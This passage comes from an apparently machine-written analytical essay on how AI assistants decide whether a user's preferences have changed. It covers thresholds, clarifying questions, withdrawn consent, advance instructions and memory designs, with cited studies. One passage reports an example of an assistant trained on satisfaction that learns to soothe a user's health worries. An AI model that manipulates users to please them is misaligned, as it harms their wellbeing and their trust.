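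Adding this wrong to H as a number is also odd, because a large enough benefit would then justify overruling the person, which the argument was supposed to rule out.

### People who imitate a change

An assistant that adapts easily is easier to manipulate. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on how well any rule can avoid this tradeoff if it considers only a message's source and the time since the old preference was last confirmed. The rate at which the rule accepts fake changes plus the rate at which it rejects genuine ones is at least 1 − δ, where δ measures how different the best feasible imitation is from a real change, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the imitation is perfect, δ is 0, and a rule that accepts only 10% of fake changes must reject at least 90% of genuine ones.

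Errors caused by manipulation are also likely to be worse than accidental ones, because the manipulator chooses them. For example, a fraudster who redirects a payment does more harm than a tired person who orders an unnecessary steak. Both points are reasons to make A larger.

Still, demanding more departures is a weak defence against someone who can send as many as they like. The limit also applies only to rules that ignore everything else, and Hossain and colleagues show that using the full history, or asking the user, can do better. A company that gets a subscription added to a person's standing order also benefits if the assistant is slow to conclude that the person no longer wants it.

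The risk of manipulation therefore justifies a high threshold for accepting a changed preference when an outsider would profit from the change, as with payments and personal data, and when the assistant can't tell who sent the message. It gives little reason to doubt a person who types that they want something different for dinner.

### One setting for many people

If a developer gives millions of assistants the same threshold, their errors can happen together. Assistants that update too readily might all rewrite their users' menus in the same week because a popular video made steak briefly fashionable. If a recession leaves everyone wanting cheaper food, assistants that update too slowly will all be out of date at once.

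Correlated errors do more harm on average than independent ones only if harm grows faster than the number of people affected, for instance because shops run out of food or a bank can't process all the changes. Suppose a million people each have an assistant with a 1% chance of error each month. If the errors are independent, about 10,000 people are affected every month. If they are perfectly correlated, everybody is affected in about one month in 100 and nobody is affected in the other months. In both cases, the long-run average is 10,000 people a month.

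When many assistants make the same error at once, it is also easier to notice and can be fixed with one correction, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its GPT-4o update. A shared setting can fail in either direction, so this argument doesn't show that either adapting or holding is worse. It is a reason for developers to test a threshold on a small share of users first, and to watch for many assistants changing course at once.

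### Different thresholds for different actions

Neither error is worse in general, so an assistant shouldn't use one threshold for everything it does. The table gives a rough ordering. Its counts come from the invented example that starts at 1%, and they are more useful for comparing the actions than for deciding what a real assistant should do.

| Action | Mistake that usually costs more | Evidence to require before adapting |
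|---|---|---|
| Recommending something new | Holding, because the person may never learn what they missed | About two departures |
| Changing a weekly menu that is easy to restore | Neither by much | About four |
| Cancelling something that is hard to get back | Adapting | Six or more |
| Letting a long commitment renew | Holding, once the deadline is close | About two |
| Redirecting money or sharing personal data | Adapting, because others may profit | Proof of who asked, whatever the count |

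A choice between two options leaves out partial adaptation, such as adding one steak dinner a week. The table also covers only what the assistant infers. When the person has given an instruction, counting departures can be the wrong method.

### Refusals and withdrawn consent

Suppose the person tells the assistant to stop ordering their groceries. If the assistant treats this as one departure from their usual choices, the probability that their preferences have changed rises from 1% to 3.9%. Even if wrongly keeping to the old preferences is twenty times as bad as wrongly adapting, the threshold for adapting is 4.8%, so the assistant keeps ordering until the person tells it a second time.

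That is clearly the wrong result, and lowering the threshold doesn't fix the underlying problem. The assistant is allowed to spend the person's money on groceries only because they agreed to it. When they withdraw their agreement, the permission ends, however likely they are to want lentils again next week. The assistant should stop at once, even if the person is just tired or angry about something else and the refusal is pure noise as a sign of what they like to eat.

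A refusal can also be evidence about the person's tastes, but the assistant should obey it however weak that evidence is. The assistant can obey fully and still leave its estimate of those tastes nearly unchanged.

Memory software often can't record this difference. Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *HabitusMem* that systems that overwrite or delete old entries can't distinguish a preference that has changed from one that the user has only withdrawn. Their system marks each belief about the user as active, superseded or retracted. A belief is retracted when the user has asked the assistant to stop using it, "which restricts its use without making it false." For example, the system can keep the record that someone likes spicy food but no longer use it to choose restaurants.

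Giving obedience a large bonus in the calculation doesn't secure this authority, as Benavoli and colleagues explain for an instruction to shut down. If obeying is worth 50 and the assistant values each further dinner it could arrange at 1, it will obey when 20 dinners are at stake but not when 60 are. No finite bonus is always large enough, because the number of tasks has no limit. An infinite bonus doesn't work either, because every option that includes obedience then has the same infinite value, and the assistant can't choose between them.

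The proposed solution is a lexicographic ordering. The assistant first compares its options by whether they comply with the instruction, and compares their usefulness only to break ties. No number of well-planned dinners can then outweigh a refusal, but the assistant can still pick the most helpful way to comply.

Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that this suits shutdown because the instruction is clear and people can prepare for what happens next, as an airline does by having a pilot ready when the autopilot turns off. Vaguer instructions are harder to interpret. "No more lentils, ever" may be a joke, or a housemate may have said it. The assistant may then doubt whether the person has refused and what the refusal covers, but such doubts don't justify deciding that a clear refusal was out of character.

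Honouring a refusal can also do harm, since the tired person who cancels the vegetable box may regret it for six months. The assistant can mention the waiting list, but it shouldn't keep buying boxes while it waits for them to reconsider. If they seem to miss the vegetables a week later, that is evidence that they would like the box back, but the assistant still needs their agreement before spending their money again.

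## Letting the person settle it: questions and advance instructions

An assistant that can't tell whether three steak orders reflect a changed preference or just noise can usually ask. But every question takes some of the person's attention, and sometimes the answer isn't useful enough to justify the interruption.

### When a question is worth asking

The value of information is how much better the assistant expects to do after hearing an answer than by acting now. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply this old idea from decision theory to language models. Their assistant asks a question if

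Σ P(y) × V(b_y) − V(b) > c

Here b is the assistant's current belief about the person, and V(b) is the expected value of the best action given that belief. The sum runs over the possible answers y, b_y is the belief after hearing y, and c is the value lost by asking.

We can rewrite this with the losses from the threshold rule, A for adapting wrongly and H for holding wrongly. Without asking, the assistant picks the action with the smaller expected loss. A fully reliable answer would remove that loss, so the assistant should ask if

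min[(1 − p) × A, p × H] > c

Suppose the next grocery order covers seven dinners, so either mistake spoils all seven. The probabilities below are those given earlier for a run of departures, assuming a 1% chance of drift at the start.

| Departures in a row | Probability of drift | Spoiled dinners that a reliable answer saves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.3 |
| 2 | 13.9% | 1.0 |
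| 3 | 39% | 2.7 |
| 4 | 72% | 2.0 |
| 5 | 91% | 0.6 |
| 6 | 97.6% | 0.2 |

If an interruption is half as bad as a spoiled dinner, the assistant should ask after two to five departures. After one it should leave the menu alone, and after six it should change the menu without asking. Asking helps most near the threshold, where the assistant is most likely to choose wrongly.

High stakes don't always make a question more valuable. With the vegetable box, the assistant can avoid the large loss without asking, by keeping the box another week, so an answer saves less than one unwanted box. An answer saves much more when both mistakes are serious, as with a lease that is about to renew.

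The formula also assumes that acting teaches the assistant nothing. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its assistant compares the value of asking with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected, after subtracting the user's effort in each case. In a question-answering task where users could correct a wrong answer, it often calculated that asking first had no advantage. Without training, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences in a household planning task. A model that the researchers had fine-tuned to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

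For dinners, this suggests showing the person the planned order the night before and letting them change it with a tap. That is less demanding than a question, but it works only if they look. Someone who puts up with unwanted lentils for a month won't correct the order either, so the assistant shouldn't treat their silence as approval.

Someone also has to estimate c. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) counts the questions, then adds penalties for those that are hard to read and for those unlikely to get useful answers. By that standard, an assistant that can see the father's visit in the calendar shouldn't ask why the person wants steak this week.

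The best question is probably how long the change should last, because the assistant can't tell that from the orders. If it asks, "Is this just for now, for as long as something's going on, or from now on?", the person can report noise, context or drift in a few words.

### Answers that mislead

The table assumes that people answer correctly. If both mistakes lose the same amount L, and the answer is correct with probability r whether or not the preference has changed, the saving falls to

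[r − max(p, 1 − p)] × L

or to zero if this is negative. After three steaks, an answer that is right 90% of the time still saves about two dinners. An answer that is right only 60% of the time saves nothing. Even if the person said their tastes had changed, the probability of drift would rise only to 49%, so the assistant would keep the old menu whatever they said.

The timing of the question also matters. If the assistant asks on the evening of the third steak, the person may answer out of the same tiredness that led to the order. In that case, "Yes, fine, steak from now on" adds little evidence beyond the order itself. Asking the next morning, before the groceries are due, helps only if the tiredness has lifted by then.

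Wording can bias an answer as well as make it noisy. Ghafouri's and Wu's studies showed that some people give very different ratings to reworded prompts, and that many will defend a choice they never made. "What would you like for dinners next week?" is more neutral than "You've done so well with vegetarian food. Are you sure you want to give it up?", which pushes the person toward the old goal because saying yes means admitting to giving up. "I see you've moved on from vegetarian food. Shall I update your profile?" pushes the person toward the new one.

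Suppose an assistant's question favors the old goal, and "no change" is the answer given by 40% of people whose preference has changed and 95% of people whose preference hasn't. If someone then answers "still vegetarian", the chance that their preference has changed falls from 39% to 21%. With a neutral question that people answer correctly 90% of the time, it would fall to 7%. An assistant that ignores the effect of its wording will be too confident in the answer it encouraged.

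Neutral wording is harder than it looks. In one of Dey and colleagues' examples of good replies, the assistant mentions the user's liking for savoury food and then asks, "is that still what you're in the mood for today?" This wording puts the old preference first and covers only today, but the assistant also needs to know what the user will want next month.

### Which replies people prefer

Dey and colleagues' study of the savoury eater who comes to like sweet things also measured when people want an assistant to ask. The researchers distinguish three kinds of preference by the evidence for them. An established preference is one the user has stated and nothing has contradicted. An uncertain preference has only thin or ambiguous evidence behind it. A revised preference is one that newer evidence has superseded, but the user hasn't yet stated what replaced it.

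Annotators read 500 dialogues in five languages and chose the reply they preferred. Three people judged each dialogue, giving about 1,500 choices. The replies followed five strategies:

| Strategy | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit: act on the recorded preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Elicit: ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Confirm: check whether the preference still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
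| Hedge: offer options without committing to one | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Recalibrate: drop the old preference and adjust | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Hardly anyone wanted a question about a settled preference. When the preference was uncertain, 55% chose a reply that asked a question, either to elicit the preference or to confirm it. Even when newer evidence had overturned the old preference, 45% chose a question and only 26% chose the reply that adjusted without asking. This makes sense if the evidence shows that the old preference is gone but not what the person wants now.

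These choices probably overstate how much people want to be asked questions. The annotators were judging conversations written for the study, so answering a question took no effort on their part. Someone who is trying to order dinner and answered a similar question last week may not want to be asked again.

The researchers then classed a strategy as suitable for a state if people clearly favoured it there. Only exploiting was suitable for an established preference. Eliciting, confirming and hedging were suitable for an uncertain one, and every strategy except exploiting was suitable for a revised one.

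### What models do instead

The benchmark follows 250 invented people, 50 in each language, through 10 to 14 sessions with an assistant, and scores about 25,000 turns. As described earlier, the eight models wrote a suitable reply and picked one from a list at different rates. The gap between these rates was widest when a preference was uncertain.

| Share of suitable replies | Established | Uncertain | Revised |
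|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a reply | 83.1% | 36.9% | 47.9% |
| Choosing from four | 90.3% | 82.4% | 83.5% |

When the models wrote their own replies, they acted mainly on the recorded preference in 83% of cases where it was established, 59% where it was uncertain and 52% where it was revised. They became somewhat more careful as the evidence weakened, but not nearly as much as people wanted. Every other strategy is suitable for a revised preference, so the 47.9% of replies counted as suitable in those cases are in effect the ones that didn't rely mainly on the old preference. Even GPT-5.4, the best of the eight models, wrote suitable replies in only 62% of uncertain cases and 68% of revised ones.

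The scoring rule counts only the main strategy in a written reply, so a model that recommends a savoury snack and then adds a question usually gets no credit. Most of the problem remained when the researchers gave credit for any suitable strategy in the reply, with scores rising only to about half for uncertain preferences and slightly more for revised ones.

Prompting made little difference. Showing the models worked examples raised their scores by 3.5 points on uncertain preferences and 4.7 on revised ones, but lowered them by 3.4 on established ones. Explicit instructions and step-by-step reasoning had similar effects. Dey and colleagues conclude that these prompts made the models more cautious in general, often by hedging, but didn't teach them when to be cautious.

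When models received an accurate summary of which preferences were established, uncertain or revised, their scores changed by less than one point in every state. Telling a model that a preference had been revised therefore wasn't enough, although models nearly always complied when told which strategy to use, as described earlier. Generating five replies and keeping the best one also made almost no difference, which suggests that a model's five attempts usually followed the same strategy.

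Training worked better. The researchers trained four smaller open-weight models with reinforcement learning, rewarding replies that used a suitable strategy, were well written and satisfied a simulated user. The share of suitable replies, averaged over all three states, rose from 48.0% to 55.5%. It rose to 65.5% when they added a reward based on the model's internal activations. A small classifier used these to predict which strategy the model was about to use, and the model earned more reward when the prediction matched the mix of strategies people had preferred in that state.

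The extra reward also helped the models with unfamiliar users. With it, they scored 6.5 points lower on the benchmark than on new conversations of the kind they had trained on, compared with 11.5 points lower without it. But the simulated users still accepted only 48% of the replies, up from 43.5% with ordinary reinforcement learning. These averages pool the three states, so we can't tell from them whether the trained models now pester people about settled preferences.

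### Simulated users who don't mind being asked

Language models played the users in this benchmark and judged whether the replies were acceptable. The labels seem sound, because human annotators agreed substantially with the model judges about which replies had a problem, and 92% of the time they picked a suitable reply from four options. But this agreement doesn't show how a person in the conversation would react.

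*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 user simulators with 451 people who carried out 165 tasks with an assistant. The simulated users were too cooperative, too alike in style and too rarely frustrated or ambiguous. They gave more positive feedback than people did, and assistants succeeded with them more often. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that simulated users made assistants look better than they were on moderately difficult tasks but worse on hard ones. The simulated users represented speakers of African American and Indian English least accurately.

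Simulators can do better with more information. When *SimulatorArena* (2025) gave them profiles of real users' backgrounds and writing styles, the simulators' ratings of assistants correlated at about 0.7 with people's ratings, for both maths tutoring and document writing. That is good enough for many comparisons between assistants, but it doesn't help much in setting c, which depends on how annoyed people get by the fifth question in a month.

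A simulated user who answers every question promptly and clearly makes asking look more worthwhile than it is. This problem also affects the study by Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, whose assistant dealt with simulated users too. Their rule may still be right, but a developer would have to measure how burdensome the questions are, and how reliable the answers are, with real people.

### Alice's instruction to ignore her

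Sometimes the person has answered in advance. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice told her assistant, for health reasons, to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and now she tells it to order fast food. Asking whether she really wants it is pointless because she will say yes, and she gave the earlier instruction because she expected to want such food.

In the previous section, the assistant had to obey a person who refused further groceries, because they had withdrawn their permission. That rule doesn't settle Alice's case, because she has given two explicit instructions, and in each she tells the assistant to disregard the other.

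In Carroll and colleagues' continuation of the story, an assistant trained to maximise Alice's satisfaction learns that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She goes back to fast food and is truly satisfied, which should worry anyone who wants to use her satisfaction to settle the question. The Alice who asked for help might be horrified. But an assistant that served only that earlier Alice would go on refusing her burgers years after the health problem had cleared up.

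### Self-binding directives in psychiatry

Psychiatric patients sometimes give their clinicians an instruction like Alice's. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, a person consents while well to compulsory treatment in a future mental health crisis, even if they refuse it then. van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, report that Dutch law has provided for these directives since 2008.

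*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey that a British charity emailed to its mailing list. Of the 932 people who completed it and reported a diagnosis of bipolar disorder, 719 (77%) thought a self-binding statement was a good idea, 120 (13%) were neutral and 90 (10%) were against it.

The researchers analysed reasons given by 565 people. Among the 463 who were in favour, 411 (89%) said that illness distorts their thinking or decisions. Many described being unwell as a distinct state in which they want things they would otherwise reject. One, who had given staff permission to detain them, wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

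Of the 65 who were against, 33 had practical worries, including that a directive might be out of date by the time anyone used it. Twenty-six said their thinking while unwell could still be valid, and 26 objected that directives could violate their rights or autonomy (some people gave both reasons). One person valued their manic periods as happy and productive, so what a psychiatrist would call a departure from their real preferences was part of what they wanted.

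The 77% figure probably overstates support. Only about 5.6% of the mailing list completed the survey or a parallel one for carers, and people with strong views may have been more likely to reply. The question was also not neutral. It began, "Some people think a 'self-binding statement' is a good idea", wording that Gergel and colleagues say they chose to stimulate critical thinking. Still, many supporters had experience of compulsion. Among those who gave reasons, 36% of supporters had been detained under mental health law, compared with 25% of opponents.

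The comparison supports Alice's first instruction in one respect. Bipolar episodes recur, so people write directives about a state they know from experience, and Alice presumably knows her cravings too. But most respondents assumed that clinicians would use a directive only after the person had lost the capacity to make treatment decisions. Alice may choose badly when she craves a burger, but nothing suggests that she has lost the ability to weigh it against her health.

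### Dworkin and Dresser on dementia

In bipolar disorder the earlier preference usually returns. In dementia it may never return, which makes an advance instruction harder to defend as protection from a passing state. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, nevertheless argues that such instructions should bind. (He is not the Gerald Dworkin whose definition of paternalism appeared earlier.)

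Dworkin holds that autonomy matters because it lets people shape their whole lives by their own values, which he calls the integrity view. Life with dementia is part of that whole, so a competent person has a right to decide in advance how others will treat them. He prefers this to the evidentiary view, on which we respect people's choices because they usually know their own interests best. On that view, instructions about dementia deserve little weight, because the person who wrote them had never lived with it. But the evidentiary view doesn't explain why we let people make choices that they themselves think are bad for them, such as smoking.

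Dworkin tests this on a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If he begs while still competent, Dworkin thinks the doctors should give him the blood, even if they are sure he will be appalled tomorrow. If an accident has deranged him, they should withhold it. The earlier instruction applies only when the person can no longer make a decision that would replace it.

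*Advance directives as a tool to respect patients' values and preferences* describes the case that made the dispute famous. Margo has Alzheimer's disease and appears to be very happy. Suppose that, while competent, she signed a directive refusing treatment for any other serious illness. Dworkin would follow it. Besides appealing to autonomy, he distinguishes people's experiential interests in having pleasant experiences from their critical interests in how their lives go as a whole. *Precedent Autonomy and Surrogate Decisionmaking After Severe Brain Injury* explains that he thinks Margo's critical interests remain what they were when she was competent and outweigh her present enjoyment.

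Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replies that directives to hasten death should sometimes give way when patients can still enjoy and take part in life. She adds in *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives* (2018) that healthy people tend to overestimate how much illness and disability would reduce their well-being. Patients often adapt to a life they once dreaded and may forget the values behind their directives. Dresser would therefore limit the power of directives and have carers consider what would distress the patient now.

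In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska disputes Dworkin's premise that people with dementia can no longer form critical interests, and questions whether they have lost the capacity for autonomy. If she is right about a particular patient, that patient's present wishes may carry the kind of authority that Dworkin reserves for competent people.

Dresser's point about prediction seems to me the strongest consideration on either side when the future state is unfamiliar, but much weaker when the person has been in that state many times. It gives some support to Alice's rule against cravings and very little to a rule against whatever she might want in ten years. The case for giving Alice her burger doesn't depend on Dresser, though. Dworkin, who defends advance instructions, would also side with her present request, because she is competent and he counts even weakness of will as an exercise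 of autonomy.

### Whether the earlier Alice may overrule the later one

A more fundamental objection to Alice's rule is that her earlier judgment isn't right just because it came first. The earlier Alice calls the later one's wishes a mistake, but the later Alice can say the same about the diet. On this view, the assistant shouldn't enforce one competent person's opinion of another, even if they are the same woman at different times.

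However, the rule can be justified without claiming that the later Alice is mistaken. A friend who is asked to keep someone's cigarettes can agree without any theory about which self is the real one. If nobody could make such arrangements, people would lose a useful way of managing temptations they know well. Alice can also still order the burger herself, so the assistant's refusal restricts her far less than a locked ward restricts a patient. The refusal would restrict her more if the assistant controlled her bank card.

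The objection succeeds against a permanent refusal, which would leave a competent adult with no way to change her mind. It is much weaker against a short delay, because Alice can drop the rule tomorrow if she still wants to, and her earlier instruction binds her for only one evening.

### Delays, expiry dates and ways out

How much a delay helps depends on how long cravings last. Suppose Alice has a craving one evening in five and would cancel the rule each time. If each evening's craving is independent of the last, she has a 20% chance of another the next evening, so asking her again then prevents four in five of the cancellations she would regret. If a bad week makes a second craving 60% likely, the same delay prevents only two in five. A longer delay would prevent more of these cancellations, but it would hold her to the diet longer if she has really given it up.

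Delaying Alice's cancellation favors the diet, because tonight's dinner can't wait until tomorrow. The delay is easiest to justify if she chose its length herself. When it ends, the assistant should ask her a neutral question, and if she doesn't reply, the cancellation should stand. Otherwise the assistant could keep her on the diet just by asking when she is busy.

An expiry date deals with a rule that Alice has outgrown and forgotten. If there is a 2% chance each month that she abandons the diet for good, the probability that the rule still reflects what she wants is 94% after three months but only 48% after three years. Asking her to renew it every few months takes little effort. It would also address a common worry in Gergel and colleagues' survey, that people change their minds without updating their directives.

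The instruction should be narrow, because "unhealthy food" could mean almost anything. If Alice has diabetes and her blood sugar drops, she needs a sugary drink, and an assistant that takes the instruction literally might refuse to order it. "No fast-food deliveries after nine in the evening" is much safer. Dworkin also requires that the person actually made a past decision with the present circumstances in mind, and doesn't accept a guess at what would fit their character. An assistant should be equally strict, and shouldn't conclude from months of healthy dinners that Alice would want it to refuse her a burger.

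Cancelling a rule should be easier than creating one. Some of the survey's respondents feared controlling relatives, or people who might befriend them for money, and a controlling partner could set up a rule in Alice's name to restrict her. The assistant should therefore check who is creating the rule and, whenever it refuses Alice something because of that rule, show her how to cancel it.

An advance instruction that a person can always cancel won't protect them in a state where they would cancel anything, such as severe mania. But an assistant has no reliable way to tell mania from an ordinary change of mind, and if it mistakes the second for the first, it will hold a competent person to an instruction they no longer want. Someone who wants stronger protection should arrange it with clinicians, who can examine them and whose decisions they can challenge.

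## Policies for when the assistant cannot ask

Sometimes an assistant has to act without asking. For example, the grocery order may close at six in the morning while the person is asleep, or the person may have already answered two questions this week and would be annoyed by a third. The assistant then needs a policy that does tolerable harm whether the three steaks reflected a changed preference or noise.

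### Going part of the way

The threshold rule chooses between adapting and holding, but a weekly menu also allows anything in between. Let x be the share of the change that the assistant makes, and suppose that losses grow in proportion to it. Adapting by x then loses xA if the preference hasn't changed and (1 − x)H if it has. Raising x increases the first loss and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal:

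xA = (1 − x)H, which gives x = H / (A + H)

For example, suppose a week of unwanted steak makes the person 4 units worse off, and a week of unwanted lentils makes them 3 units worse off. Then x is 3/7, so the assistant should plan three steak dinners and four lentil dinners. The person loses about 1.7 units whichever explanation is right, whereas planning only steak would risk a loss of 4 and planning only lentils would risk a loss of 3.

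This formula doesn't use the probability of drift. If the assistant knows that probability, the split never beats the threshold rule on average, because the expected loss is linear in x and so is lowest at one end of the range. After four departures, when the probability of drift is 72%, switching the whole menu has an expected loss of 1.1 units, while the split still loses 1.7. Protection against a bad estimate is worth the extra 0.6 units if the four departures might all come from one bad week, because the split does better than a full switch whenever the true probability is below 57%.

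Losses may also grow faster than the share. One unwanted dinner hardly matters, but seven in a row are miserable. If losses grow with the square of the share, the expected loss is (1 − p)Ax² + pH(1 − x)², and it is smallest at

x = pH / [pH + (1 − p)A]

After three departures, p is 39%, so x is 1.17 / (1.17 + 2.44) = 0.32, or about two steak dinners out of seven. The expected loss is 0.8 units, compared with 1.2 for keeping the old menu and 2.4 for switching completely. In this case, a compromise is best even if the assistant's probability is exactly right.

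Both formulas assume that a small change does only a small part of the harm. For someone who is vegetarian on religious grounds, one steak may do most of the harm that seven would. Other actions, such as renewing a lease, can't be divided at all. The assistant could renew the lease with a probability of 4/7, which would give the same average losses as the linear split. But the person would still suffer either the full harm of a mistake or none of it, and would have good reason to object to having the choice made at random. For an indivisible action, the assistant can only apply the threshold rule and try to postpone the decision.

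### Two estimates at different speeds

An assistant can keep a fast and a slow estimate of the same preference. In the protein example, suppose the fast estimate closes half of each gap and the slow one closes 2%. Both start at 30 grams. After three steaks, the fast estimate is 47.5 grams and the slow one is about 31. The assistant can plan tomorrow's dinner from the fast estimate and the standing order from the slow one. If the person then goes back to lentils, the fast estimate falls to about 31 grams after four dinners, and the standing order barely changes.

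If the person has gone back to meat, the slow estimate takes 35 dinners to move halfway to the new level, and the standing order is out of date throughout. A designer could shorten this delay by having the assistant raise the slow estimate to match the fast one when a gap between them lasts, for example when the fast estimate stays at least 10 grams higher for ten dinners. But a bad fortnight would trigger the same change. Keeping both estimates lets the assistant serve a whim without planning around it, though somebody still has to decide how long a change must last before it counts as more than a whim.

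### Reversible steps and higher thresholds

A reversible step can reduce the expected loss, as in the case of the vegetable box with the six-month waiting list. At a 72% probability of drift, cancelling had an expected loss of about 7, compared with about 0.7 for keeping the box another week. If the supplier lets customers skip a week, skipping has an expected loss of only 0.28, because the worst outcome is missing one box the person wanted.

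Small steps can add up to a large one, though. An assistant that skips the box every week for six months has in effect cancelled it, without enough evidence to do so. Skips should therefore end automatically unless new evidence arrives. This allows the opposite error, because someone who no longer wants vegetables will keep getting the occasional box until the assistant is sure.

Requiring more evidence for more serious actions lets the assistant change the menu but keep the vegetable box. But serious choices tend to come up rarely. A person chooses dinner every day and a pension fund perhaps once a year, so an assistant that waits for six departures from their usual pension choices will wait six years. It could look for evidence in smaller decisions, but a person's dinner choices are a poor guide to how they want to invest.

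### Discounting old evidence

Another policy is to give older evidence less weight. If each dinner counts for 95% as much as the one after it, a dinner from two weeks ago has about half the weight of last night's. An assistant that weighted every dinner equally would need more than 180 steak dinners to outweigh 180 lentil dinners. With the discount, it needs 14, because the old dinners' total weight can never exceed 20 times the weight of the latest dinner.

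*Statistical Priors for Implicit Preferences* (Gan, Tang and Liu, 2026) describes discounting and sliding windows, which use only recent evidence, as standard remedies for drift. It notes that the remaining error depends on how much the preference drifts. In a running average, keeping 95% of the weight of old evidence at each update is the same as using a constant learning rate of 5%, so the trade-off between lag and jitter still applies.

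Discounting also loses information that is true but rarely comes up. If the person's father visits every two months, the evidence from the steaks on his last visit has only about 5% of its original weight when he returns. The assistant has to learn about the visits again unless it stores them as a separate context.

Discounting by date creates a further problem. Suppose the person spends two months in hospital and orders no groceries. When they come home, all their lentil dinners together have a weight of about 0.9, so a single steak outweighs months of vegetarian food, even though they did nothing in hospital to suggest a change. Discounting by the number of later dinners avoids this, but then the assistant makes no allowance for anything that did change during the stay.

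### Ignoring changes that don't matter

Some changes in preference don't call for a change in behaviour. If a person used to value a lentil dinner 3 units more than a steak and now values it 1 unit more, the assistant should still order the lentils.

An assistant could therefore change the plan only once keeping it has lost more than changing it would. Suppose switching to a new menu takes 5 units of effort, because it means finding new recipes and using up the lentils. If the person now values steak 2 units more per dinner, keeping the old menu has lost more than 5 units after three dinners. If they value it only 0.1 units more, this takes over 50 dinners, and a preference that slight may well have reversed by then. By design, this policy under-updates on small changes to spare people constant adjustments.

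This policy can miss a changed preference, because the assistant can add up these losses only if it learns how much the person would have liked the alternative. If it offers only lentils and tofu, and the person picks lentils as often as before, a new fondness for steak won't show in their choices. The assistant has to offer steak occasionally, even when it expects the person to like it less, so people whose tastes haven't changed will get a few dinners they enjoy less.

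*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) proves a limit on how well an assistant can do without feedback. Suppose a person's preference switches once, at a random point in 100 dinners. Even if the assistant knows what the person will switch to, the best it can do is serve the old dinner for the first half and the new one for the second, which gets 25 dinners wrong on average. If the person accurately corrects mistakes, the assistant can switch after the first mistake and get only one dinner wrong. An assistant that can't ask beforehand therefore depends heavily on how people react afterwards.

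### Learning from corrections

Liang and colleagues tested this with 40 simulated users of a household robot and 20 simulated shoppers. After the agents learned each user's preferences, the researchers replaced those preferences with new ones. After a second round of learning, agents that had learned only from corrections succeeded in about two-thirds of tasks in both settings. Letting agents also ask questions raised the success rate by at most 3.4 percentage points.

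An agent that could ask questions but not learn from corrections succeeded in only 35.7% of the robot tasks, compared with 44.8% for an agent with no memory. It was confident in its notes about the old preferences, so it saw no reason to ask.

The guarantee of one mistake per change assumes that every correction reflects the person's real preference. Suppose someone's tastes never change, but on one evening in five, at random, they want a different dinner, always the same one. If the assistant rewrites its notes whenever they complain, the notes always describe what they wanted the evening before. The assistant then gets the unusual evening wrong, and usually the next one too, when the person wants their normal dinner again. The notes are wrong about a third of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32). If the assistant never rewrote them, they would be wrong only a fifth of the time. Liang and colleagues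 acknowledge that their system doesn't explicitly handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

Their prompts do include a drift detector. A language model reads the user's feedback and answers "Yes" or "No" to whether it indicates a change in an earlier preference. The prompt suggests looking for phrases such as "changed my mind about" and "no longer like". It also instructs the model to answer "No" if the user is only adding a conditional preference, such as liking something when tired. This helps keep context-dependent wants out of the standing preference, provided the user mentions the context.

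The detector depends on how people phrase their feedback. "Now I prefer steak", typed on a tired evening, matches the prompt's examples and could cause over-updating. A month of "steak tonight, please" does not match them, so the assistant could under-update. The prompt also contains only the latest feedback, so the detector can't take into account that someone announces a new diet every January. In one of the published examples, the simulated user explains that they used to prefer herbal tea but now prefer coffee, whereas real people often explain such changes less clearly.

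### Why novelty is not drift

*SPRInG* doesn't need the person to announce anything. It looks for text that the model finds surprising, given what it has learned about the user. It compares the probability of the text under the original language model (p_base) with its probability under a version trained on the user's earlier writing (p_user):

score = −log(p_user / p_base) + log p_base

The logarithms are averaged over tokens, the short pieces of text that the model processes. The first term is high when training on the user has not made the text more predictable. The second term penalises gibberish, to which both versions of the model assign low probability.

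Suppose the original model gives two texts an average log-probability of −2 each. If the user's version gives the first text −1.5, the text's score is −2.5, because that version has already learned the pattern. If the user's version gives the second text −2.4, its score is −1.6, so the system is more likely to train on the second text.

A high score means that the user's version of the model hasn't learned this pattern yet. It can't show whether the person has abandoned the old pattern, which is what drift means. A tired person's clearly worded request for steak would score high, and so would an abstract by a researcher who has changed subject but still wants the same writing style.

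The system also trains on the highest-scoring 30% of each batch, whatever those scores are. If someone writes 100 reviews and their preferences never change, the system still treats 30 of the reviews as signs of drift.

The scores were useful for one of the two tasks tested. *SPRInG* measured how many words the model's text shared with what the user wrote. For research abstracts, this measure was 0.300 after training on everything, 0.312 with a random 30%, and 0.324 with the highest-scoring 30%, so half of the improvement came from training on less data. For product reviews, the figures were 0.309, 0.312 and 0.313, so choosing at random worked almost as well. *SPRInG* acknowledges that passing noise can cause "false drift", but reports that the system was reasonably robust in further tests.

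### Rules for what to store

*CarryOn* backs up its rule against storing one-off requests with a second check. After each plan ends, a background program rereads the conversation and applies the same rule to anything the planner missed. If the person revises a preference, the new entry replaces the old one.

This keeps a request made on a tired evening from changing the standing menu. However, if someone asks for steak "tonight" every night for a month, their profile may not change, because each request is worded as temporary. Replacing old entries also makes it harder to undo a change that was only a whim.

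The robot also keeps notes on where objects are, which are easier to correct because it can observe an object's location directly but not a person's preference. If it looks in a cupboard and finds the carrot gone, it must update the notes, and a checking program rejects its next plan if it hasn't.

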